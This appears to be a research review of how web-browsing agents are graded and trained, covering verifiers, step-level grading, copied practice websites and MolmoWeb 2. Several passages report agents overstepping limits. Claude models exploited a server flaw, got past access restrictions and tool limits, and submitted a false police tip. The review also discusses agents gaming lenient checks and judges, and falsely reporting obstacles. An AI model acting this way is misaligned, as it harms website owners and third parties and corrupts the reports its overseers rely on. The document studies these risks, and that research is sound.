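One task was to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The criteria were to identify the product, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as possible without completing it. The attempt produced 14 screenshots, each scored for its relevance to each criterion. The tenth scored 10 out of 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the purchase, and the last scored the reverse. A judge that sees only the last three screenshots, like the one in PAE, would have had no evidence of which product the magazine recommended.

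In the second scoring, the verifier found that the agent had written "Caron" where the page showed the brand name "Cardon", and deducted a point. The search for side effects matters more in other attempts. In one, the task was only to compare delivery options for a coolant sensor, but the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart.

The verifier also treats missing evidence as a failure when the agent should have looked further. For example, an agent fails if it names the best ice hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the two divisions, even if every fact it gives is on the page. The same rule should catch an agent that names the "cheapest" product without sorting the list.

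### Conduct, outcome and blame

The Universal Verifier gives two results. The outcome is a yes or no on whether the user's goal was achieved. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned / points available

Both sums include only the criteria that apply, and a score of at least 0.8 counts as a success.

The process and outcome results differ mainly when something on the website blocks the task. An agent stopped by a human-verification test, a login page or a sold-out product can receive full marks for process if it reports the problem, even though the outcome is a failure. It loses process points for avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing information or giving up after one try.

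An agent also loses points only once for each mistake. In one task, the agent had to find the net worth of the person with the longest surname among the members of two boy bands. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but kept the points for finding Timberlake's net worth.

Scoring process separately from outcome could help training, because an agent could then learn from sensible behaviour even when a website blocks it or fails to load. However, a process score could also teach the agent to report obstacles it could have got around.

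Badly written criteria can make a verifier wrongly fail an agent. In one task, the agent had to find a concert in Nashville and then songs by its performers. An older version of the verifier also required a ticket price and two kinds of links that nobody had requested, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With better criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their verifier's improved agreement with people to better criteria.

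### Agreement with human graders

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench from attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. Microsoft's own experts graded 140 attempts on one set of tasks. Outside annotators graded 106 attempts on Online-Mind2Web. These are the results for outcome:

| Judge and underlying model | Microsoft set: kappa | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Online-Mind2Web set: kappa | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
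|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier accepted 8% of failures, far fewer than the older judges did, but that rate is still a problem when an agent rarely succeeds. The percentages imply that the Online-Mind2Web set contains about 17 successes and 89 failures. The verifier accepted about 12 of the successes and 7 of the failures, so its precision (the share of accepted attempts that were successes) was about 62%. The same calculation gives 30% for WebJudge with o4-mini and 22% for WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o.

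The 1% rate on the Microsoft set is probably too optimistic. The set has only about 59 failures, so if the verifier accepted one of them, the true rate could be as high as 9%. Rosset and colleagues also developed the verifier on this set, over 32 rounds of changes.

The labels for the Online-Mind2Web set have a different weakness, because annotators could change their initial grades after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. The table uses the final labels. Against the initial grades, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the attempts the annotators had considered successful. Its false positive rate hardly changed, at 5%, so the evidence that it rarely accepts a failure doesn't depend on the annotators having seen its reasoning.

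Many of the annotators' changes corrected real errors. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several requirements. It set the right filters, and an annotator at first accepted its answer, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the same results. Of 34 changed outcome verdicts, 31 went from success to failure. Still, the annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning but not the other judges', so the comparison favours the Universal Verifier.

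Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This is true of the final labels, which two annotators gave after seeing the verifier's reasoning. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.53 on those labels. Before they saw the reasoning, it was 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39.

### The design and the model behind it

The older judges became stricter when they ran on GPT-5.2, but their kappas stayed well below the Universal Verifier's. Rosset and colleagues take this as evidence that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design.

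Their other experiments suggest that the model matters too. On the Microsoft set, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of failures when it used GPT-4o throughout, and 15% when it used o4-mini. The design clearly helps, since its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge with the same model. But its false positive rate was low only with the newer models, and it varied among them, from 17% with GPT-5.1 to 7% with GPT-5.4.

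The Universal Verifier's scores also cast doubt on published success rates. WebVoyager's judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6% on the WebVoyager tasks, while the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9%. For an agent built on GPT-5, the figures were 90.6% and 71.0%. The true rates probably lie in between, because the Universal Verifier rejects many successes.

### Use in training

Rosset and colleagues did not test the verifier as a training signal. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues later used it to filter training data in *Fara-1.5* (2026). GPT-5.4 attempted tasks on live websites, and the researchers kept only attempts with a process score of at least 0.8. Two further checks removed attempts in which the agent wasted many steps or took an irreversible action without permission.

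Three small models then learned to imitate the remaining attempts, along with data from recreated sites and other sources. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web. Because these models imitated a stronger model's filtered attempts, the result doesn't show whether an agent can safely train on its own attempts as graded by the verifier.

It also provides little evidence about the value of a strict filter, because Awadallah and colleagues don't compare it with a weaker one. WebJudge graded GPT-5.4 as successful on 83% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. At that success rate, even WebJudge's error rates in the table would give a precision of 91%, compared with 98% for the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts.

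### Grading individual steps

An attempt correctly judged successful can still contain bad steps, which then enter the training data. He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *WebSTAR*. (This is not the He of WebVoyager.) OpenAI's computer-use agent made 16 attempts at each of 1,326 tasks from OpenWebVoyager, and GPT-4o accepted 13,338 of the attempts. o4-mini then scored every step from 0 to 10. For each step, it described the screen, considered whether the action helped, and compared the action with three alternatives.

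Fewer than half of the steps in accepted attempts passed. The researchers kept the bad steps as context, so that the student could see how the agent recovered from them, but did not train it to reproduce them. In the notation used earlier, they maximised

Σₜ mₜ · log π(hₜ, aₜ | q, cₜ)

where mₜ is 1 if step *t* scored above 5 and 0 otherwise. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all 97,000 steps averaged 29.9% on ten WebVoyager sites. Trained on only the 46,000 good steps, it averaged 39.6%, and it improved on every site.

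On 100 steps that people also graded, o4-mini agreed with them 73% of the time (a kappa of about 0.46). Filtering with this imperfect grader still made the data cleaner, since people approved of 77% of the steps it passed, compared with 52% of all the steps. The exact threshold made little difference as long as it removed the worst steps. With equal amounts of data, thresholds from 4 to 8 gave scores between 40% and 43%, while a threshold of 2 gave 30%.

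He and colleagues also trained a small model, StepRM, to reproduce o4-mini's scores, much as OpenWebRL's researchers distilled GPT-4.1. StepRM filtered training data about as well as o4-mini for a 32-billion-parameter student and somewhat less well for a 7-billion-parameter one. He and colleagues suggest using StepRM to reward each step in reinforcement learning, but they haven't tried this. An agent trained this way could learn to produce steps that merely look helpful.

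### Saving the useful part of a failed attempt

Filtering by step removes bad parts of successful attempts. Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, did the reverse and kept the good parts of failed ones. Their method splits a task into constraints, such as a city, an arrival date and a number of guests. A judge then reads the page after each step and calculates the share of constraints that the agent has met:

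constraint satisfaction rate = constraints met / all constraints

The researchers kept each attempt up to the point where this rate first reached its maximum. If the agent had stopped too early, they rewrote the task to fit what it had done. For example, they dropped the number of guests from a search for a hotel in New Orleans on 8 February for three people. Of 150,000 attempts by two large Llama models, only about 16,000 met every constraint, but about 65,000 had a usable part.

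A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on the usable parts completed 29.9% of 120 booking tasks on live websites, compared with 25.0% when it trained only on full successes. With so few tasks, this difference could easily be due to chance. A version that also trained on unsuccessful attempts scored 29.4%, so the experiment gives little evidence that careful selection helped.

The most useful finding for other judges is that adding the list of actions made this judge's verdicts match human ones less well. It also raised the success rate the judge gave Anthropic's computer-use agent from 16.8% to 21.8%. When the list showed that the agent had typed "New York", the judge often treated the text as having reached the right field. The Universal Verifier also reads the actions, but then checks them against screenshots. The method of Logeswaran and colleagues suits bookings better than searches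 for the cheapest or nearest option, where no single page shows whether the agent has compared all the alternatives.

### CLIFT: yes-or-no questions about the agent's own run

*CLIFT* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, October 2026), a Salesforce project, turns a judge's verdicts into a bank of yes-or-no questions that the agent can answer about its own attempt. Each question applies to certain web addresses and has a polarity of +1 if "yes" indicates progress or −1 if it indicates failure. During training, the agent's original model answers the questions, without the changes made by training.

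An answer counts only if the question has proved reliable. Training compares the answers with scores from a strong judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and calculates the question's lift, which is the judge's average score when the answer is "yes" minus its average score when the answer is "no". It also keeps a running measure of error, α, based on how often the answers disagree with the judge. A question with enough observations, a large enough lift and an α below a limit α* receives the weight

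w = polarity · |lift| · (1 − α/α*)

All other questions, including those whose lift contradicts their polarity, have a weight of 0. Suppose the judge's scores average 0.7 when the agent has applied a date filter and 0.3 when it hasn't. The lift is then 0.4, and if α is half of its limit, the weight is 0.2.

At each step, the weights of the questions answered "yes" add up to a score V, and the reward is

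r = r_judge + β · max(0, V)

where β sets how much the questions count. The questions can therefore raise the judge's reward but never lower it. This prevents unreliable questions from wiping out the reward, but it also means that they can't directly correct a judge that wrongly accepts an attempt. They can do so only indirectly, because GRPO compares attempts with each other and a false success may earn a smaller bonus than a real one.

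All of the training took place on recreated sites, in WebArena-Infinity, which imitates business software such as Gmail and PayPal, and in VisualWebArena. On WebArena-Infinity, where coded checks graded the results, an open model with 31 billion parameters improved from 61.8% to 64.7% with ordinary GRPO and to 72.6% with CLIFT. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two methods is about 4 to 12 points. But CLIFT also used the judge's scores for individual steps and compared attempts page by page, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the questions.

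The researchers used live websites only to test whether the questions help choose among finished attempts. On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5.5 made up to four attempts per task, and a model picked one based on the answers to these questions. This raised the success rate from 49.7% to 61.0% without changing the agent. The researchers had first rewritten the questions for live sites and recalibrated them on judged attempts from the same benchmark, which may have helped.

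Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CLIFT depends on its judge. If an agent's claim to have applied a filter makes the judge more likely to rate the attempt a success, a question about whether the agent made that claim will have a high lift, and CLIFT will treat that question as reliable.

### VeriCUA: inspecting the application and abstaining

All of these judges depend on what the agent happened to see. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Google and the University of Hong Kong, lets the judge look for more evidence. After an attempt ends, the judge explores the device to learn what applications, folders and databases it contains. It then lists the requirements and chooses how to check each one, for example by taking a new screenshot, reading a file or querying a database. It can't change anything on the device.

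VeriCUA applies fixed rules to the evidence to reach a verdict. The agent's statement that it has finished never counts as proof that a requirement was met. One reading of stored data can confirm a requirement, but refuting one takes two separate findings. If VeriCUA has refuted no requirements but some are still undecided, it abstains. In one phone task, the user wanted a single video, but the agent recorded three and reported success. Two other judges accepted the attempt as a success, while VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's storage.

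The main results come from phone and desktop tasks:

| Tasks | Failures accepted by a judge of the final screenshot | Failures accepted by VeriCUA | Attempts VeriCUA decided | Accuracy when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (AndroidWorld) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| Desktop (OSWorld) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| Scientific software (ScienceBoard) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

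Abstaining works well for choosing training data because researchers can leave out an uncertain attempt instead of guessing. But VeriCUA recognises fewer successes when a task has more requirements, so it would remove more of the long tasks, as other strict judges do.

VeriCUA's advantage nearly disappears on web tasks, where Sun and colleagues tested it only on recordings. On 715 attempts from WebArena, it was 82.7% accurate, compared with 81.3% for the next best judge, a difference of about ten attempts. It had no stored data to read, and it relied on a first impression for 23% of the attempts. A judge on a live website can't read the site's database either. It could open the site and repeat a search, but prices and availability may have changed by then, and repeating a booking or a post would have consequences.

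### Costs, unclear standards and long training

Thorough judging takes many model calls and tokens. The Universal Verifier made about 65 calls for an attempt with 47 screenshots. An attempt with ten screenshots and three criteria would need up to 28 calls. At that rate, OpenWebRL's estimated 43,200 verdicts would take up to about 1.2 million calls, compared with 43,200 at one call each. VeriCUA used 150,000 to 208,000 tokens for each WebArena recording, several times as many as three simpler judges combined. A smaller distilled judge would use less compute, but it might have new flaws.

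Even with better judges, people disagree about what counts as success. The two annotators for CUAVerifierBench disagreed on about a fifth of outcomes before they saw the verifier's reasoning. In one task, an agent listed the services at a UPS location although no page showed them. An annotator accepted the list at first because the services sounded normal for UPS. Whether such an answer is a success depends on whether the user wants a plausible answer or a checked one. The stricter standard is safer for training because rewarding guesses makes the agent guess more often.

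Coded checks can also be wrong. Sun and colleagues think that about 18 of the 28 desktop attempts that VeriCUA accepted but the official check rejected were really successes. If they are right, VeriCUA's false positive rate on those tasks was about 5% rather than 14%.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns long training against these judges. A low false positive rate should at least make a judge's flaws harder for the agent to find. Suppose again that 5% of OpenWebRL's attempts contain one kind of invented claim. At WebJudge's 40% false positive rate on Online-Mind2Web, the agent would receive about five false rewards per iteration. At the Universal Verifier's 8%, it would receive about one, which is fewer than any exploited flaw produced at the start of Lyu and colleagues' main mathematics experiments.

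But 8% is an average over the mistakes of a single agent that never trained against the verifier. The verifier may accept some rare kind of mistake nearly every time, and an agent in training would have many thousands of attempts to find it. Updating the verifier during training might help, and part of that work could be automated. When Rosset and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 continue improving their verifier, it found changes that raised agreement with people without making the verifier accept more failures. But kappa varied from 0.64 to 0.71 between runs with identical prompts, so some of the improvement may be noise.

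## 2026: practising on live websites or on copies of them

Live practice has problems that a stricter judge doesn't solve. Websites block agents, change between attempts, and act on whatever an agent submits, including its mistakes. In 2026, several research groups had models build copies of websites for agents to practise on instead. Copies are safer, and code can check what an agent did on them, but an agent may learn habits that fail on the real web.

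### What live practice costs

Many websites try to block automated visitors. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, left out 80 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks because the sites blocked web agents or caused similar problems. OpenWebRL's developers paid for a browser service to get past such obstacles.

Live practice is also slow. In *WEBLICA*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) cut the time per browser action from about 1.5 seconds to 0.05–0.15 seconds by hosting websites on their own machines. Overall training ran only 30–40% faster, presumably because the model's computation takes up much of the time.

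Experiments on live websites are hard to repeat because the pages change. If researchers train one version of an agent in March and another in April, the second practises on different prices, stock and page layouts, so a small difference in their scores may come from changes to the websites.

### How a blocked page becomes a false label

When a site blocks an agent, the judge correctly scores the attempt 0 because the task wasn't done. But that score wrongly labels the agent's behaviour as bad, since the same actions would have succeeded on another visit.

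Suppose an agent always completes a task unless the site blocks it, and the site blocks two of five attempts. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Under GRPO, each successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.82 and each blocked one gets −1.22, so training discourages the searches and clicks in the blocked attempts. If the blocks are random, these errors largely cancel out over many groups, since the same actions also appear in successful attempts.

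Blocks that depend on the agent's behaviour don't cancel out. A site might allow reading but block a visitor who applies several filters within a few seconds. The agent could then learn to avoid filters or to leave the site for Google. These habits are useful if users' agents meet the same blocks, but not if thousands of practice visits from one research group triggered the blocks.

Filtered imitation ignores blocked attempts, so they add no wrong examples, but they change the mix of websites in the training data. Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks on each of two groups of sites when it isn't blocked, and one group blocks three-quarters of its visits. If the agent practises equally on both, only a fifth of its accepted attempts will come from the group that blocks it more.

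Loading failures can also produce false successes. If a page doesn't load, the agent may answer from memory, and a judge that accepts any claim the screenshots don't contradict may pass the answer. Changes in availability also make labels inconsistent, because the same actions can succeed one time and fail the next if the last hotel room has been booked in between.

### Actions with real effects

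Real websites also act on what an agent sends them. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. These cases arose in evaluations and internal use, not in the training loop of attempts and verdicts that web-agent researchers use, but they show what can happen when a capable agent works unsupervised on the live web.

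Anthropic sorted the cases into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

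The best-known case used a setup similar to a task proposer combined with an agent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page about an unsolved homicide had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the site contained no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

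The instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but the police still received a false statement.

The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

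A training run could easily repeat this kind of mistake. OpenWebRL's agent made about 54,000 attempts, far more than people could read as they happened. Fara-1.5's filter removes attempts in which the agent took an irreversible action without permission. Such filtering protects the training data, but by then the website has already received the form or order.

The reward can also encourage such actions. Anthropic describes most of its cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. If the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, an agent that completes the task by working around a restriction gets a higher reward than one that stops and reports it. A judge would have to penalise the workaround to prevent this, but most judges used in training check only whether the agent did the task.

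### VeriEnv copies a website and writes its own checks

VeriEnv, the system that Chae and colleagues released in March 2026, lets an agent practise without visiting real sites. It works in five steps:

1. Copy: GPT-5.2, working as a coding agent, receives screenshots of a real website. It writes a working version with its own pages, server software and database, which it fills with invented entries. It also writes a small software library that can query the database directly.
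2. Repair: the coding agent opens the copy in a browser, compares it with the screenshots, and fixes the faults it finds. A reset script restores the database to its original state.
3. Propose: a model writes about 50 tasks for the site, each with a short program that finds the answer through the library. Running the program also shows whether the task is possible.
4. Check: the program's result becomes the standard for grading, for example a name and a price that the agent's answer must contain.
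5. Practise: the agent attempts the tasks through the browser, without access to the library. Chae and colleagues keep the attempts that pass the check and fine-tune the agent on them.

The last step is filtered imitation, with code instead of a model judging the attempts. In one task on a copy of a rental site, the agent has to sort apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and give the name and monthly price of the first. A model judge would have to determine whether the agent sorted the list. VeriEnv's program queries the database for the cheapest listing and compares it with the agent's answer.

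Copying a site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including debugging and writing the tasks. For the 97 sites used in training, this comes to about $350, less than the $545 that GPT-4.1's verdicts cost in one OpenWebRL run. The researchers can also reuse the copies. However, 39 of the 136 candidate sites never became usable, usually because the coding agent had not written a working startup script or had produced no valid tasks.

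### Coded checks make mistakes too

Four graduate students examined a sample of 30 tasks and sites. They could complete 90% of the tasks as described, but found that only 76% of the coded checks graded the task correctly. Because the sample was so small, the true share of correct checks could be between about 60% and 90%.

Most of the errors came from resetting the database, which could fill it with different random entries while the check still used the old answer. The paper gives two different answers to the Columbus apartment task, perhaps for this reason. According to Chae and colleagues, rerunning the programs after a reset finds and corrects these errors.

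A coded check always gives the same verdict on the same attempt, so its errors are systematic. A check with an outdated answer usually does little damage, because it rejects every correct attempt and the task drops out of the training data. A lenient check is worse because it can accept attempts that didn't complete the task. One VeriEnv task is to sign in to a copy of an electronics shop, save two products, and report the total number of saved items. The check looks only for the answer "2", so an agent could pass without saving anything. Another task is to report how severe a drug interaction is and what the advice is, but the check looks only for the word "minor". Repeated training could spread such shortcuts just as it spreads tricks that fool a model judge. However, a person can read and correct a coded check, which is much harder to do with a model.

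*InfiniteWeb*, from January 2026, also builds websites together with code that scores attempts on them. *OpenComputer* takes the same approach with desktop software, and compared coded checks and a model judge with people's verdicts on 120 tasks. The code's verdicts matched people's on 113 tasks (94%), and the model judge's matched on 95 (79%). The difference is too large to be chance, but code can inspect desktop software's files and settings, whereas live websites keep theirs on their own servers.

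More accurate grading may not produce a much better agent, since Wan and colleagues found only a small gap between agents trained with coded checks and agents trained with existing model judges.

### Results on sites the agent had not seen

Chae and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Both work from text alone, so these were not multimodal agents. The researchers excluded every website that appears in the tests. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

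| Agent | WebArena-Lite (165 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web, accessible tasks (220) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 13 (7.9%) | 29 (13.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B after VeriEnv | 23 (13.9%) | 45 (20.5%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 5 (3.0%) | 25 (11.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B after VeriEnv | 21 (12.7%) | 54 (24.5%) |

Miller's formula gives 95% confidence intervals for Llama's gains of 4 to 15 points on WebArena-Lite and 6 to 20 points on Online-Mind2Web. Qwen's gains are less certain, with intervals of −1 to 13 points and 0.3 to 14 points respectively. WebArena's own checks graded WebArena-Lite and a small version of WebJudge graded Online-Mind2Web, so the agents can't have raised these scores just by learning the flaws of the checks they trained on.

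VeriEnv's advantage over existing training data is less clear. Llama completed 53 of the 220 Online-Mind2Web tasks after training on the Agent Data Protocol, a large collection of earlier agent data, and 54 after training with VeriEnv. Chae and colleagues attribute the small gap to overlap between that collection and the test. On WebArena-Lite, where they expected no such overlap, VeriEnv led by 21 tasks to 15. All the trained agents remained well below GPT-4o, which completed 52 tasks there.

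VeriEnv also seems suited to repeated training on one website. Chae and colleagues copied sites from WebArena and trained an agent on the copies over several phases, treating the originals as real services that the agent could not practise on. The agent's scores rose from phase to phase on all three kinds of site they report. The gains were larger and steadier than with PAE's method, especially on the shop and the content-management system.

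But the websites, tasks and grading all differed from PAE's, so correct rewards may not be the main reason. Coded checks also don't prevent every kind of decline, as the collapse of Lin's coding models showed.

### Weblica: stable pages with a model judge

Weblica, which Apple released in May 2026, makes its pages repeatable by using invented websites and recordings of real ones, but a model still grades the agent's attempts.

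A webpage is made up of a site's many responses to the browser's requests. Weblica saves these responses and replays them later offline. Some requests contain a time or session code that changes at every visit, so the software can't match them to the recording. Weblica therefore replays each session once, finds the requests that failed to match, and writes rules that ignore the parts that changed.

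Kar and colleagues kept about 15,600 recorded sites and tasks that an agent built on Qwen3-VL-32B could complete from the recording. This removes impossible tasks, but also tasks too hard for that agent. Recordings are also poor for practising actions that change a site, because they can't contain the site's response to an action nobody took during recording.

The invented sites are meant to fill this gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built each one around a skill such as choosing a date, a subject such as aviation, and a visual style. It produced 2,560 training sites with 44,227 tasks. In one task, the web agent must open a profile page, change a rider's number from 42 to 77, rename the team and save. The browser stores the changes, so the agent can practise editing an account without affecting anyone.

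GPT-4o judged the attempts because many of the tasks are open-ended. It agreed with people 88% of the time. The untrained model scored 57% on held-out invented sites. If the agent succeeds at that same rate, and the disagreements split evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, about 89% of the attempts the judge accepts would be real successes.

Kar and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B a warm start on 51,700 successful attempts by the 32-billion-parameter model, then trained it with a variant of GRPO on 10,000 tasks of each kind:

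| Test | Untrained | After Weblica | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 28.6% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| DeepShop (live) | 24.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
| WebTailBench, less common tasks (live) | 21.8% | 33.5% | 11.7 |
| New invented sites | 56.9% | 70.6% | 13.7 |

The gain on live sites was nearly as large as the gain on invented ones, but some of it may come from the warm start, whose demonstrations used tasks for real websites. Online-Mind2Web is also not a fully independent test, because Kar and colleagues chose which skills the invented sites should cover by analysing a model's attempts at the benchmark's tasks.

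Agents that practised only on invented sites did better on most tests than agents that practised only on recordings of real ones. Covering a wide range of actions may therefore matter more than reproducing real pages exactly.

### The case for each

The best argument for live websites is variety. WebGym's tasks cover more than 100,000 sites, while VeriEnv trained agents on 97 copied sites. Wider coverage helped WebGym's agent, and adding more copied sites generally improved VeriEnv's agents too. Live sites also have pop-ups, slow pages, sold-out products and confusing menus, which users' agents will encounter but a coding agent wouldn't think to reproduce. Sites that depend on documents or video, such as YouTube, are especially hard to copy.

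OpenWebRL's results support live practice to some extent. Its 4-billion-parameter agent scored 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 39.2% for Weblica's larger agent. But OpenWebRL also started from a different model, gave the agent information about the effects of its actions and used the paid browser service, so the difference in scores doesn't show that live sites are better for practice.

Agents can practise things on a copy that they should never try on a real site. On VeriEnv's copies, they create accounts, sign in and fill shopping carts, all of which InSTA's later rules prohibited on live sites. The researchers can undo everything afterwards. They can also compare two training methods on exactly the same pages.

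Even the invented content may help. VeriEnv's copy of a recipe site lists a gluten-free cinnamon crumb cake as Korean, so an agent has to read the page to give the expected answer. On a real site, it might guess correctly from memory and learn not to read the page. Copying sites raises legal questions, and Chae and colleagues recommend copying only those whose owners have given permission.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by using live sites for looking things up and copies for tasks that change something. This would still expose live sites to a lot of automated traffic, and the agent would have to recognise which actions change something. Instructions can easily leave out an ordinary form, as Claude Haiku 4.5's tip shows.

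### Does practice on copies work on the live web?

The most direct comparison comes from *DR Tulu 2*, in which Chen, Faria and colleagues trained agents that answer research questions by running searches and reading the results. Their simulated environment is a stored collection of documents with its own search engine. To build it, they predicted what an agent would search for on each question, fetched the matching webpages once and added them to the collection.

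In tests with live search, the agent scored 27.5% before training, 35.4% after practising with live search and 38.2% after practising in the simulation. The simulation reduced search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average wait per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. Chen and colleagues conclude that practising in the simulation does not reduce live performance.

This result depends on how well researchers build the simulation. Earlier work had found that agents trained on local search did worse on the live web, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments a fixed collection such as Wikipedia worked less well than the expanded one. However, a weaker local search engine produced more persistent agents that scored higher on the live web, so some difficulty in practice seems to help.

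The finding may not extend to agents that click and fill in forms. A search engine takes a line of text and returns text, and searching doesn't change the pages. A local collection can hold the same pages as live search, so the two differ mainly in which pages appear first. A copied website also has to reproduce how the original behaves, such as whether a date box accepts typing, whether a filter needs a separate button, and what happens after a mistake. An agent that practises on a copy with simpler controls can learn a sequence of clicks that fails on the real site.

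Search and filters, which many web tasks depend on, were the weakest features of VeriEnv's copies. In the students' checks, search worked on only 81% of the sites and filters on 88%, while navigation and forms always worked. Chae and colleagues argue that the gap between copies and real sites should be small when a copy reproduces the original's functions faithfully, and their results on live sites show that at least some of the practice transfers. But they didn't train the same agent on the live originals, so it isn't known how much was lost by using copies. A fair test would train the same agent twice on the same tasks, once on live sites and once on copies, and have people grade both versions on live sites that neither had practised on.

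## What carries over to new websites and harder tasks

Practice is only useful if it helps with websites and tasks that the researchers didn't choose. A gain on a test can show four different things, depending on how the test differs from the training:

- New tasks on practised sites. The WebVoyager test set measures this for OpenWebVoyager's agent, which had practised on all 15 of its sites.
- Unseen sites. OpenWebVoyager held back six sites for this purpose, and each of WebGym's 1,167 test tasks uses a different site that was absent from training.
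- Longer tasks. Odysseys, a recent test set, includes long tasks that cross several websites.
- Real users' work. The usual test sets cover little of this. Users leave out requirements, change their minds halfway, and want things done in their own accounts.

Whether a test site is new to an agent depends on the agent's training data, so the same test can measure different things for different agents. VeriEnv excluded every Online-Mind2Web site from training. OpenWebRL removed training tasks that overlapped with its tests, but other tasks on the same sites may have remained.

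A website can be familiar even if the agent never trained on it. The underlying model's training data probably included a lot about Amazon, for example. Many small shops also run on the same software as each other, so a new one may work like one the agent has already used.

### MolmoWeb 2

The newest system trained on live websites is MolmoWeb 2, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released on 2 December 2026. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) presents it as a family of agents that developers can adapt to their own websites and use for long browsing tasks. Ai2 published the weights and training data for versions with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

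At each step, the agent receives the task, the current screenshot and a text record of its last 30 steps, according to *MolmoWeb 2* (yoon731, 2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum. It writes its reasoning and takes one action. To click, it gives horizontal and vertical coordinates from 0 to 1000, whatever the screen size.

Training began with two stages of imitating demonstrations, which Local Model Watch's *Ai2のMolmoWeb2-9B* (2026) describes as distilled, meaning that other models produced them. The agent then practised with GRPO on 20,000 live-web tasks, about nine times as many as OpenWebRL used. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judged each complete attempt in a single call. Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) reports that Ai2 also made each training step about three times faster by running the process asynchronously. In asynchronous training, the agent usually keeps attempting tasks while the training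 software updates the model.

Reinforcement learning raised the 27B model's score from 64.8% to 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web and from 37.8% to 46.0% on Odysseys. The finished model scored 94.2% on WebVoyager. On Online-Mind2Web, the 9B model finished at 66.8% and the 4B model at 60.3%.

Miller's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 18 points for the Online-Mind2Web gain. The width of a published interval suggests that Odysseys has about 200 tasks. If so, the interval for the Odysseys gain is −1 to 18 points, and that gain could be due to chance. Comparing the two versions task by task would probably narrow both intervals.

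GPT-6 Luna graded both the practice attempts and the Online-Mind2Web test, so some of the 27B model's 10.5-point gain may come from learning what GPT-6 Luna accepts. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-6 Luna marked 35.2% of the model's test tasks as failed, and it would have had to start accepting about 30% of those failures to produce a false gain that large. For OpenWebVoyager's gain, the corresponding figure is only 7%.

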